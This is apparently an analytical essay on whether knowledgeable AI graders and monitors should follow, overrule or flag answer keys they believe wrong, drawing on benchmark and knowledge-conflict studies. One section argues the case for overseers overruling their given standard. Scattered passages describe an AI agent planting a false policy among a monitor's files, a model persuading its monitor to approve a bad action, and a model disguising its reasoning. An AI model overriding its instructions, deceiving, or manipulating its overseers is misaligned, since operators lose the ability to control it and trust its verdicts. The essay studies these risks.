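Scores for later models show no steady improvement. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, gives 78.9 for GPT-5, 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 80.3 for ByteDance's Seed1.8. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 72.3 for GPT-5.2, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.9 for Seed2.0 Pro. Small gaps mean little, since GPT-5 averaged about 75 over the two languages in Zhang and colleagues' tests, roughly four points below its score in the Seed1.8 report. ByteDance researchers also helped to create the benchmark, so its own models' scores should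 be treated with some caution.

The Seed2.0 card also includes SimpleQA Verified, a test of recalled facts, which allows a rough check on whether knowledge makes models worse at following odd instructions. Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did best on it by a wide margin, with 72.1 and 65.4, and they also had the two highest Inverse IFEval scores, 79.6 and 80.9. GPT-5-mini recalled fewer facts than GPT-5.2 (26.0 against 36.8) and scored slightly higher on Inverse IFEval (74.8 against 72.3), so the larger model in a family does not always do better. Nine models from four companies are too few to settle the question, but these results show no sign that models with more stored facts are worse at following odd instructions.

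### From odd instructions to impartial verdicts

Three of the eight kinds of question concern only style: deliberate typing errors, uncommented code and unusual formatting. They make up 366 of the 1,012 questions. Leaving out comments goes against a model's usual style, but it doesn't require the model to set aside any beliefs about the world.

Other tasks are closer to an overseer's work. Mid-turn Instruction Modification resembles a case where an operator amends a policy and needs the overseer to apply the latest version. Instructional Induction tests whether a model reads the question in front of it. In one example, two people run the length of a 400-metre path at different speeds, and the model must say how far each ran. An overseer marking answers to an altered version of a famous puzzle could make the same mistake by solving the version it remembers. Deliberately Incorrect Answers requires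 a model to know the truth and still write something false. This directly tests whether the model can keep its output separate from its beliefs, but it doesn't give the model an outside standard to apply.

Counterfactual Answering is the closest test to the overseer's task. One passage attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells, and the model must say who wrote it according to the passage, without correcting the error. An overseer needs the same discipline to mark by a key that wrongly lists Melbourne. On the 54 English questions, the larger Qwen model scored about six points higher than the smaller one without thinking and about four points lower with thinking, a difference of only two questions. In Chinese, the larger model was ahead by six or seven points both with and without thinking. These results support at most a modest benefit from size, while thinking added between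 16 and 27 points across the two languages.

Even this category tests more than the ability to set knowledge aside. One question asks for a description of China's Grand Canal with the letter "b" added to every word, and Claude 4 Opus failed it by writing "unifytb". Claude 4 Opus still had the highest score in the category, 85.2, among the models tested in English. An overseer with a similar error rate would get many disputed entries wrong.

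The benchmark's grading is more direct evidence about judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded Counterfactual Answering by comparing each response with scoring criteria. For the *Baskervilles* question, those criteria must have required it to accept H. G. Wells as the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts on two responses to each question with scores verified by human experts, and Gemini's matched every time in this category. So a capable model can apply a standard that almost certainly conflicts with its knowledge. However, the researchers had chosen the most accurate judge and prompt for each category, explained the scoring in detail and supplied examples. Before these improvements, their first judge was right 88% of the time across the benchmark.

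An overseer may also have to judge an argument whose conclusion it rejects. "All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; therefore whales live on land" is a valid argument with a false premise and a false conclusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a research competition in which systems judge whether such arguments are valid. The score rewards accuracy and penalises the "content effect", the extent to which a conclusion's believability changes the verdict. The paper cites earlier findings of humanlike content effects in large language models. A model that could follow any odd formatting instruction might still call the whale argument invalid because the conclusion contradicts its knowledge of whales.

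## The case that an overseer should sometimes overrule what it is given

If an examiner noticed a misprint in the official answers and still used it to mark correct answers wrong, few people would call that good marking. On the third view of AI overseers, a model makes the same mistake when it marks by a key it knows is wrong.

The standards an overseer is given can be wrong because of carelessness or because someone planted them. An AI agent might leave a false policy among the files its overseer reads so that its actions appear to comply. An overseer that never objects repeats every such error, and its marks don't reveal the problem because they all match the standard it was given. Supporters of this view think it is wasteful to choose a knowledgeable overseer and then forbid it to use what it knows.

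### Marking without a key

An overseer's knowledge matters most when it has no answer key. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with full answers, and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then acted as judges.

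In one task, the judge had to choose the right one of two responses to the same question. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| What GPT-4o had to judge by | Questions it had answered correctly itself | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

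Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer itself. But a correct reference made up for most of what it didn't know, and a much smaller model with human-written references could judge better than GPT-4o without them. So the study supports giving overseers good reference answers at least as strongly as it supports relying on their knowledge.

Krumdick and colleagues also edited some references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. Judges sometimes noticed the error and overruled the reference. But more often, when they passed a response that contradicted a wrong reference, they had misread it and claimed that the two agreed.

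Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested judge models' knowledge of a task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer. Across three languages, judges without a reference accepted too many wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched human markings.

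Current models have the same weakness on hard enough questions. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with answer keys computed from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 agreed almost perfectly with the correct marks when it had the key (0.98), but its agreement was only 0.56 without it. Giving it up to eight passages from the literature raised agreement only to 0.58, since so few passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of devices. Without the key or the passages, it accepted 11% of wrong answers and rejected 31% of right ones.

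*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple explanation: a judge without a reference has to solve the question itself and compare answers. Suppose it solves a four-option question with probability c, independently of the candidate, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It then rejects a right answer with probability 1 − c and accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/3. If c = 0.7, these rates are 30% and 10%, which happen to be very close to those of Claude Opus 5.5, though the solar-cell questions were open-ended.

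### How often keys are wrong

Answer keys written by models can be very unreliable. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those answers were either wrong or correct but based on invalid reasoning.

Expert-written answer keys also contain errors, and *Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-studied case. Its makers estimate that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set, but that figure is low for some subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers incorrect or misleading, using human review and AI analysis of the published literature. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check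 its answer fully.

The way the makers selected questions probably made this worse. According to the project page for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question reached human review only if several leading models failed it, or did no better than chance on multiple choice. A model that answers correctly "fails" a question whose key is wrong, so faulty questions pass this filter easily. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submissions have a wrong key and models can answer 80% of all questions. The filter keeps 19 of the 95 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so 21% of the remaining questions are faulty. The real submissions were presumably harder for models, which would weaken the effect.

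In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and explanation, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose between or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

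The 1,143 questions include some where only the explanation was faulty, so not all of them had wrong keys. The models' scores give a better idea of how many did. GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on text questions with a revised question or answer, and 10 points on the whole text-only test. If the revised questions account for the whole rise, they must be about a quarter of the test. Some of those revisions only fixed formatting or an ambiguous question, but some of the uncertain questions probably have wrong keys too.

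The organisers now maintain a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the test prevent further gains.

These audits show that answer keys need checking, but they don't show that an overseer should replace the answers it thinks are wrong. Even on the corrected test, GPT-5.2 answered only 43% of text questions correctly. If it had graded every question by its own answer, it would have used a wrong answer 57% of the time, compared with perhaps a quarter under the original key. Newer models know more, and a sensible overseer would object only when it was confident, but models often make mistakes in the same subjects as experts.

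Overruling looks better on easier tests. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was right on 61. Replacing the key with that answer would have cut the number of wrong keys from 63 to at most 8.

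### Telling a false hint from a fair instruction

An overseer allowed to overrule what it is given needs to resist false information without resisting legitimate instructions. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) tested both abilities in eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The researchers added false hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "hint: the correct answer is A" when A was wrong. Every model became less accurate, but on average the larger model in each family lost a smaller share of its accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 68% to 14%, and Llama 3.1 70B from 82% to 58%.

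The larger models might have been ignoring all hints, so the researchers also tried true ones. Nearly all the models then scored close to 100% on most of the tests, including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Llama 70B scored only 42% on GPQA without hints, so it must have been using them. With false hints, its score fell to 3%. It seems to have resisted false hints mainly where it could already answer correctly.

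In a further control, the models were told to choose a wrong answer on purpose. On MMLU, Llama 70B's accuracy fell to 18% and Llama 8B's to 43%, so the larger model followed the instruction better. But on ARC, a test of school science, Llama 70B still gave the right answer 66% of the time, compared with 44% for Llama 8B, and Google's Gemma models often hardly complied.

The last control checked whether large models had memorised the tests. The researchers removed the MMLU questions and left only the answer options, and most models still scored well above chance. But so did a model whose training data contained no MMLU questions, and its accuracy declined much like that of a Llama model deliberately trained on the test. Samsami and colleagues conclude that models can often infer the question from the options, though they don't rule out some memorisation.

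Newer work only partly agrees. Kukreja and colleagues' results point the same way, but Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 do not, since that model often accepted plausible false passages. *Resisting Correction* (2026) found the opposite fault, in which a model disregards information it should use. Its prompts included a hint about how confident the model ought to be. An instruction-trained model reported that figure accurately when told to, but in natural conversation it largely ignored low figures and overstated its confidence by about 40 percentage points. The version without instruction training kept following the hint. Researchers were still building tests and training methods for the original problem, in which models use information they should disregard, in September 2026, when *When Context Misleads* (2026) presented both for misleading rules in prompts.

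A hint is evidence, not an instruction, so a model that rejects a false hint disobeys nothing. The study by Samsami and colleagues therefore shows that larger models are better able to notice a wrong key, but it does not settle what they should do when they notice one.

### Follow, overrule or flag

An overseer that doubts an entry in its answer key can silently follow the entry, silently overrule it, or mark by the key and flag the doubt for someone to check. Suppose 50 of a key's 1,000 entries are wrong. The overseer objects to a share t of the wrong entries (true objections) and a share f of the 950 right ones (false objections). Suppose also that its own answer is correct whenever it objects to a wrong entry. An error is any item it marks by a wrong answer.

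errors when following = 50

errors when overruling = 50 × (1 − t) + 950 × f

Overruling gives fewer errors when 50t is greater than 950f. The overseer must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to object to a wrong entry as to a right one, which means more than half of its objections must be correct.

The table compares three overseers. The last is based on the rounded rates at which Claude Opus 5.5, working without a key, rejected wrong and right answers in the solar-cell study. The flagging column assumes that a person checks every flag and always decides correctly.

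| Overseer | True objections | False objections | Errors if it follows | Errors if it overrules | Errors if it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 50 | 29 | 10, after 59 checks |
| Hasty | 80% | 10% | 50 | 105 | 10, after 135 checks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 without a key | 89% | 31% | 50 | 300 | about 6, after 339 checks |

The careful overseer reduces the number of errors by overruling, while the hasty one catches just as many wrong entries but doubles the number of errors. The third row shows that an overseer can catch nearly every wrong entry and still do far more harm than good. That row is probably too pessimistic, because Han and colleagues measured its rates on AI-written answers that were mostly wrong, and a judge that knew an entry came from an expert would presumably object less often.

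The case for overruling also weakens as keys improve. If only 1% of entries are wrong, even the careful overseer makes about 22 errors by overruling the key and 10 by following it. More knowledge favours overruling only if it reduces false objections faster than operators correct their keys.

Requiring several models to agree before overruling should reduce false objections, and the MMLU result is encouraging. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that polling a judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated. Models from different companies may also share mistakes learned from the same web pages.

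Letting an overseer overrule its answer key gives the models it grades a reason to argue, because the overseer might accept a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. Under a fixed key, that defence would get no credit. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a judge's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably track correctness, so training a model on such verdicts can reward it for persuading the judge. An agent could likewise try to get a bad action approved by convincing its monitor that the policy was mistaken.

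Flagging avoids much of this, because a flag doesn't change a verdict until someone has checked it. It should appeal to people who want overseers to be controllable, since every verdict still follows the supplied standard. It should also appeal to people who want overseers to use their knowledge, since the operator learns which entries look wrong. In the example, checking the careful overseer's 59 flags removes 40 of the 50 errors, while a full audit would require checking all 1,000 entries. When verdicts are used as rewards, the operator can leave flagged items out of training until someone has checked them.

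The benefit depends on the checker, though. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If the checker accepts every flag, flagging has the same effect as overruling and leads to the 300 errors in the last row of the table. Operators could ask the checker to answer the question before seeing the overseer's objection.

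Some overseers also object too rarely for their flags to be much use. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study in which 14 models assessed AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. Most models nearly always approved the feedback, whether or not it was correct. The researchers' remedies include a "minority veto", which lets a few dissenting models overrule the majority. Under the same rule, an entry flagged by a few overseers would go to a person even if most accepted it.

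An operator can instead authorise departures from the standard in advance. *GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, has its judges compare each essay with a reference solution but credit deviations that are legally sound. A judge that credits such a deviation is still following its instructions. This approach makes sense when a question has several good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a correct reference helped judges with single-answer questions, but in news summarisation it undid most of the benefit of showing them the source article. Advance permission may also suit monitors that have to stop an agent before a person can check a flag.

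Flagging requires an overseer to record that an entry in the answer key is wrong and then mark by it anyway. A model that can't keep its beliefs out of its verdicts may flag the Melbourne entry and still fail the candidate who wrote "Melbourne". Lee and colleagues deliberately put wrong answers into keys to test whether judges could mark by them.

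## Whether larger models hold on to their stored knowledge more

If knowledge makes overseers harder to direct, larger models should keep to their stored knowledge more often when a text contradicts it. Researchers have tested this since 2021, mostly with question answering rather than grading. They give a model a passage containing a false answer and see whether it answers from the passage or from what it learned in training. Their results conflict on the effect of size, partly because the studies measure different things.

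### Swapped names

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War, and it still answered Germany.

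They scored models by a measure that most later studies have kept:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

A model that always follows the altered passage scores 0%, and one that always keeps to the original answer scores 100%. The ratio ignores answers that match neither, although these were common.

The researchers compared four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, after training each further on a large set of questions and passages. The ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew, both on questions from that set and on new questions whose answers appeared in it. It also rose for the largest models when the answers were new.

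This is the steepest size trend in the question-answering studies, but it may not mean that larger models are more likely to give a stored answer when they have one. Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. A model can pass that check by finding the answer in the passage, without having it stored. If it never learned whom the US fought, it has no stored answer to give instead of "Taiwan". Suppose that models of every size give their stored answer half the time when they have one. If the share of questions for which they have one rises from 30% to 100%, that alone raises the ratio from 15% to 50%.

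*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the similar problem that the memorization ratio can't separate different kinds of behaviour when a model may not know the original answer. It instead proposes a "susceptibility score", which measures how far a model's answers shift as the context changes.

### Two quantities in one number

For an overseer marking by a key with false entries, the override rate is the product of two quantities:

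override rate = share of false entries that contradict a belief of the model × share of those cases in which it overrides

Suppose a small model holds a contrary belief about 40% of the false entries and overrides in 30% of those cases. A large model holds a contrary belief about 90% of them and overrides in 20%.

small model: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

large model: 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18

The large model overrides 18% of the false entries and the small one 12%, even though the large model sets each belief aside more readily. To override no more entries than the small model, the large one would have to override in at most about 13% of conflicts. So for the same pair of models, the pessimistic view could be right about the total number of overrides while the optimistic view is right about how readily the larger model sets aside each belief.

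The first quantity can't exceed 100%. If the large model learned the truth about every remaining false entry, its override rate would rise only from 18% to 20%. The best models already know everyday facts, so any large change in override rates on those facts must come from the second quantity. New knowledge can create more conflicts with keys in specialised subjects.

The calculation also leaves out the true entries, which a model may dispute because it is mistaken. Suppose the key has 1,000 entries, 50 of them false. The small model is wrong about 20% of the 950 true entries, the large one is wrong about 5%, and each overrides at the same rate as before. The small model then overrides 57 true entries and 6 false ones, while the large model overrides about 10 true entries and 9 false ones. Because the large model departs from the key far less often overall, an operator with an ordinary, mostly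 accurate key would see it as the more obedient of the two. Only an operator who needed the false entries enforced would notice a problem.

### Passages written to convince

To separate the two quantities, researchers must find out what a model believes before contradicting it. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked eight models to answer questions from memory and give supporting background. They then showed each model its own background text and dropped any question on which it changed its answer, since that belief was evidently not firm. They kept both correct and mistaken beliefs in the study.

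With these checks in place, the researchers first repeated the name swaps. Larger models in the Llama 2 and Vicuna families still kept to their own answers more than smaller ones, despite an instruction to answer from the passage. So the size trend with swapped names isn't only due to how much knowledge the models have stored. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better at detecting incoherent text. For example, one altered passage makes London the capital of the USA but then mentions the Washington Monument, which still points to the original answer.

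They then had ChatGPT write fluent passages in support of the false answers, and most of the resistance disappeared. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions about named subjects. The last three columns show memorization ratios with different mixtures of passages for and against the model's belief.

| Model | Correct from memory | Two passages against | One for, two against | One for, one against |
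|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 24.1% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 43.0% | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 23.8% | 1.7% | 29.5% | 45.9% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion | 28.6% | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% |

When the passages were coherent, model size had no consistent effect in these tests. Models of both sizes nearly always gave up their beliefs when every passage contradicted them. When one passage supported their belief and two contradicted it, the larger Llama model gave up its belief more often than the smaller one, while the larger Vicuna model did so less often. On a second test, made of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the same mix of passages swayed the larger model more in both families.

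The two-factor calculation can be estimated by assuming that the smaller Llama 2 model knows the fact a false passage contradicts in 24.1% of cases, and the larger model in 43.0%. If each model then keeps to its belief at the rate in the table, the smaller would hold on to the correct fact in about 0.6% of all cases and the larger in about 1.3%. The rate roughly doubles, mostly because the larger model knows more, but it is very low for both. These figures are only estimates, because the ratios in the table also cover mistaken beliefs.

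In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite trend to Longpre and colleagues. They compared twelve models from four series, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and used only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without supporting evidence. When the models saw one passage supporting their belief and one contradicting it, the memorization ratio fell with size within each series. For Llama 2, it fell by about 5 percentage points from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, and by another 6 points at 70 billion. The ratio also depended on the order of the passages. With the contradicting passage last, it was 56% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 39% for the largest.

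The selection of questions may exaggerate this trend. A larger model answers more questions correctly, and the additional ones are probably about more obscure subjects. Jeripity Venkata found that models give up facts about such subjects more easily. If Su and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, the larger models' sets contained more facts that were weakly held, and those models could look more pliable for that reason alone. The same applies to the PopQA figures above. A better comparison would use only facts that models of every size know.

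Su and colleagues' task also differs from an overseer's. It gave the model two conflicting passages without saying which to follow, so a model that preferred the one it agreed with wasn't disobeying anyone. Their result conflicts with Samsami and colleagues' finding that larger models resisted false hints better. But that study compared accuracy over whole tests, where larger models start out knowing more, so its results again mix how much a model knows with how firmly it holds on to that knowledge.

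### Susceptible to what?

In *ConflictBank*, Su and colleagues describe larger models as "more susceptible to conflicting knowledge", meaning that contradictory text sways them more. Xie and colleagues use the word the same way when they call models susceptible to disinformation. But Longpre and colleagues also ask whether certain models are "susceptible to knowledge conflicts", and the main symptom they describe is that a model ignores the passage and repeats what it has memorised. In that older sense, the *ConflictBank* result would mean that larger models rely more on what they have memorised, which is the opposite of what Su and colleagues report.

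*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), which tests how far arguments change models' positions on contentious issues, summarizes Su and colleagues' finding as larger models being "more susceptible to knowledge conflicts", but doesn't say whether they favor their stored knowledge or the text they are given. The difference matters a good deal for overseers. A grader that text sways easily will apply an answer key that contradicts its stored knowledge, which is what its operator wants, but a monitor that is swayed as easily may accept a false policy that an agent has planted among its files.

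An overseer should be able to use either its stored knowledge or the text it is given, as requested, so even a clear trend toward one of them in larger models would not show whether they have that control. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) comes closer to testing this by asking models for both their stored answer and the one in the conflicting text. GPT-4 was more accurate at both. This is early, limited support for the optimistic view, since a model could improve at both only by keeping the two sources separate.

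### Newer models

Jeripity Venkata also used PopQA, with models from 2025 and 2026. When a single contradicting sentence came before the question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. In 2023, the two Llama 2 models followed contrary passages about 97% of the time. The texts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that several years of added knowledge have made models resist a single contrary text.

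Simply having the models answer before seeing the sentence had a larger effect, lowering the figures to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. An overseer that works out the answer before looking at the answer key is in much the same position. However, these prompts didn't tell the models which source to use, and GPT-5.2 has erred in both directions when told.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models adopted the document's answer in most cases on all but one dataset. The GPT and Claude models kept their stored answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. If capability were the main cause, the three leading commercial models would probably behave alike, so the difference seems to come more from how companies train them.

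The same study recorded whether models pointed out the conflict. Usually they followed the document without mentioning it. In every model, mentioning the conflict was strongly associated with keeping the stored answer, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that overseers will flag a doubtful entry and still grade by it. Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes noted the conflict and followed the document anyway. But Gemini and the open-weight models often noted it only in their reasoning, not in the explanation for the user, so an operator who reads only the verdict and explanation would miss the warning.

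In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) tested methods of reasoning instead of facts. They told models to solve problems with a type of reasoning that didn't suit the task, such as looking for the most likely explanation when the answer followed strictly from the premises. The models ignored the instruction and used the suitable type in 43.5% of cases, and followed the instruction despite its unsuitability in only 18.6%. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes disguised its choice by using phrases from the instruction, such as "simplest hypothesis", while deducing the answer from a premise.

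The abstract of the paper's first version, from April 2026, suggested that larger models rely more on stored memory. The May revision dropped this claim, for which the evidence was indirect. Models often got the right answer even when they reasoned in an unsuitable way, which might mean that they recalled it from memory, but the study didn't test what knowledge they had stored beforehand. Its more direct measure, how often models complied with the instruction, showed no general trend with size. The larger Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models complied more than the smaller ones, but in the Llama family the 70-billion-parameter model complied less than the 8-billion-parameter model, whose rate of 65.1% was the highest in the study. Tan and colleagues conclude that compliance depends mainly on training after pretraining.

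*The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) also found opposite trends with size in two model families, though "memory" in this study means notes from earlier tasks that a system retrieves and adds to an agent's prompt, not knowledge stored in the model. On 611 web-browsing tasks, adding these notes changed the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by −2.0 percentage points at 9 billion parameters and +1.7 at 27 billion. For Google's Gemma 3, the changes were +1.0 at 4 billion, −0.3 at 12 billion and −3.4 at 27 billion. These figures show whether the notes helped, not how often the models followed them.

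In another experiment, the researchers wrote plausible but wrong notes and measured obedience by whether the agent's first action followed the note. Five models complied 63% to 72% of the time, with little relation to size. Qwen3.5 complied 69% of the time at 9 billion parameters and 66% at 27 billion. Where they complied, the smaller model's success rate fell from 26.4% to 17.0% and the larger one's from 49.0% to 23.5%. The larger model's rate fell further because it started higher, which someone looking only at success rates could easily mistake for greater obedience.

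Taken together, the studies that measure obedience or check models' beliefs first don't support the claim that larger models generally hold on to their knowledge more. The exception is text with visible signs of tampering, which larger models seem to resist more. An answer key usually gives only a bare entry, with no surrounding passage that could reveal an error, so Jeripity Venkata's single sentences are probably the closest match to it.

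### Training as a rival explanation

Differences in training could explain many of the contradictions between families. Longpre and colleagues trained their T5 models on passages from a search system, which sometimes failed to find one containing the answer. The memorization ratio rose when they used lower-ranked passages and fell when the training passages always contained the answer. This makes sense because a model that often sees useless passages in training can do better by remembering answers than by reading. It may also explain part of their size trend, since a larger model can memorize more of the training answers and so has more to gain from relying on memory.

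*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports this interpretation. Models showed little memorization when their search system was good at finding the answer, and their memorization ratio fell as they received more passages. Jeripity Venkata puts the ratio below 3.6% when models received 50 to 100 passages, all altered in the same way.

Longpre and colleagues also added altered passages to the training data, equal to about a quarter of the original set. For these passages, the substituted answer counted as correct, so the model could no longer rely on memorised answers. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with unaltered passages fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on those questions, but rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Changing the training data therefore removed nearly all of the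 reliance on memory without making the model smaller.

Training can also weaken what a model knows without changing how it treats supplied text. Su and colleagues continued the pretraining of several models on mixtures of true and false statements. With only one false statement for every two true ones, the rate at which two of the models gave the original answers from memory fell by 41.5% and 37.6%. Yet when the researchers supplied a passage supporting the original answer, the models used it as reliably as before. In the two-factor calculation, the contradictory data reduced the number of firmly held facts but not the models' tendency to use supplied text. Jeripity Venkata cites a related 2025 study by a different Chen and colleagues of repetition, inconsistency and skew in training data. It found that models favor stored knowledge for facts they are confident of and supplied text for facts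 that are new to them.

Instruction training can increase a model's reliance on the prompt at first, but this effect can reverse as training continues. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked models from the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families during instruction training on several public datasets. When the supplied text contradicted the models' stored knowledge, their reliance on the text rose early in training and then fell, even while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

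The researchers trace the reversal to training examples in which the supplied text agrees with the model's stored knowledge. For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and include a passage naming Canberra. The model can answer correctly from either the passage or its stored knowledge, and training rewards both equally. Early on, examples that can only be answered from the passage have the most influence, because the model makes most of its mistakes on them. Once it has learned those, the remaining examples increasingly strengthen its tendency to answer from stored knowledge.

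A larger model knows more at the outset, so it can answer more of its training examples without reading the text. If developers train a small and a large model on identical data, the large one may therefore get less practice in relying on the text. Size would then appear to make models hold on to their stored knowledge, when the actual cause is a dataset that suits the smaller model better. The flipped-label experiments, in which instruction training left Flan-PaLM unable to reverse its answers, may be another case of training strengthening prior knowledge. Developers could check for the problem by testing saved versions of an overseer on keys with false entries throughout its training. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it because their text agrees with what the model already knows.

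## How models grade when they disbelieve the answer key

Lee and colleagues had 13 models grade answers using keys with false entries, in the most direct test so far of whether overseers follow a key they think is wrong. Most of the models often marked answers wrong that matched a false entry. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5, almost never did, which makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that greater capacity doesn't help.

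### Four pairings of key and answer

The questions came from four public datasets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and FreshQA, which sorts questions by how quickly their answers change. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA. Each question had its original answer and a false replacement, and GPT-4o or GPT-5 wrote a sentence or short paragraph supporting each answer. Human annotators checked the results.

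Each judge marked both candidate answers by both versions of the key, which gives the same four pairings as in the Canberra and Melbourne example. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that follow whichever key the judge has, and the main measure compares the two:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the swapped key

The table shows results for science questions with random swaps, in which the false entry is an answer taken from another question. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

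| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, swapped key | Gap | Passes the false answer that matches the swapped key | Fails the true answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 2.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
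| Qwen-3-30B thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 13.8 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 40.0 | 92.7 | 24.0 |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o's 49.8% reflects a consistent habit rather than guessing. With a false key, it failed most of the answers that matched the key and most of the true answers. An overseer that passes only answers consistent with both the key and its own knowledge would score exactly 50%. One that grades entirely by stored knowledge would score zero. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading by stored knowledge alone, passing 77% of the true answers that contradicted its key.

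The small Qwen-3 thinking model made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o. It passed most answers that matched the false key and most true answers as well. With a faulty key, GPT-4o would give scores that are too low, and the small thinking model would give scores that are too high.

These figures also give bounds on how controllable the judges are. GPT-4o passed only 14% of the false science answers when the key listed them, so its verdict can have changed correctly with the key in at most 14% of cases. GPT-5's rates imply that its verdict did so in at least 94% of cases.

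The accuracy gap can be misleading on its own, because a judge that passed every answer would have a gap of zero. When the false key entries for science questions were plausible, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 9.2 points and GPT-4o had a gap of 22.0, but GPT-4o marked more accurately with either the correct or the false key. The Llama model passed more than half of the false answers even with the correct key, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

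### Size and thinking

Lee and colleagues state that all their judges lost substantial accuracy under swapped keys, and that the fault persists as capacity increases. As a test of this, the next table compares the accuracy gaps under random swaps, in percentage points, for a smaller or older model and a larger or newer one.

| Comparison | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
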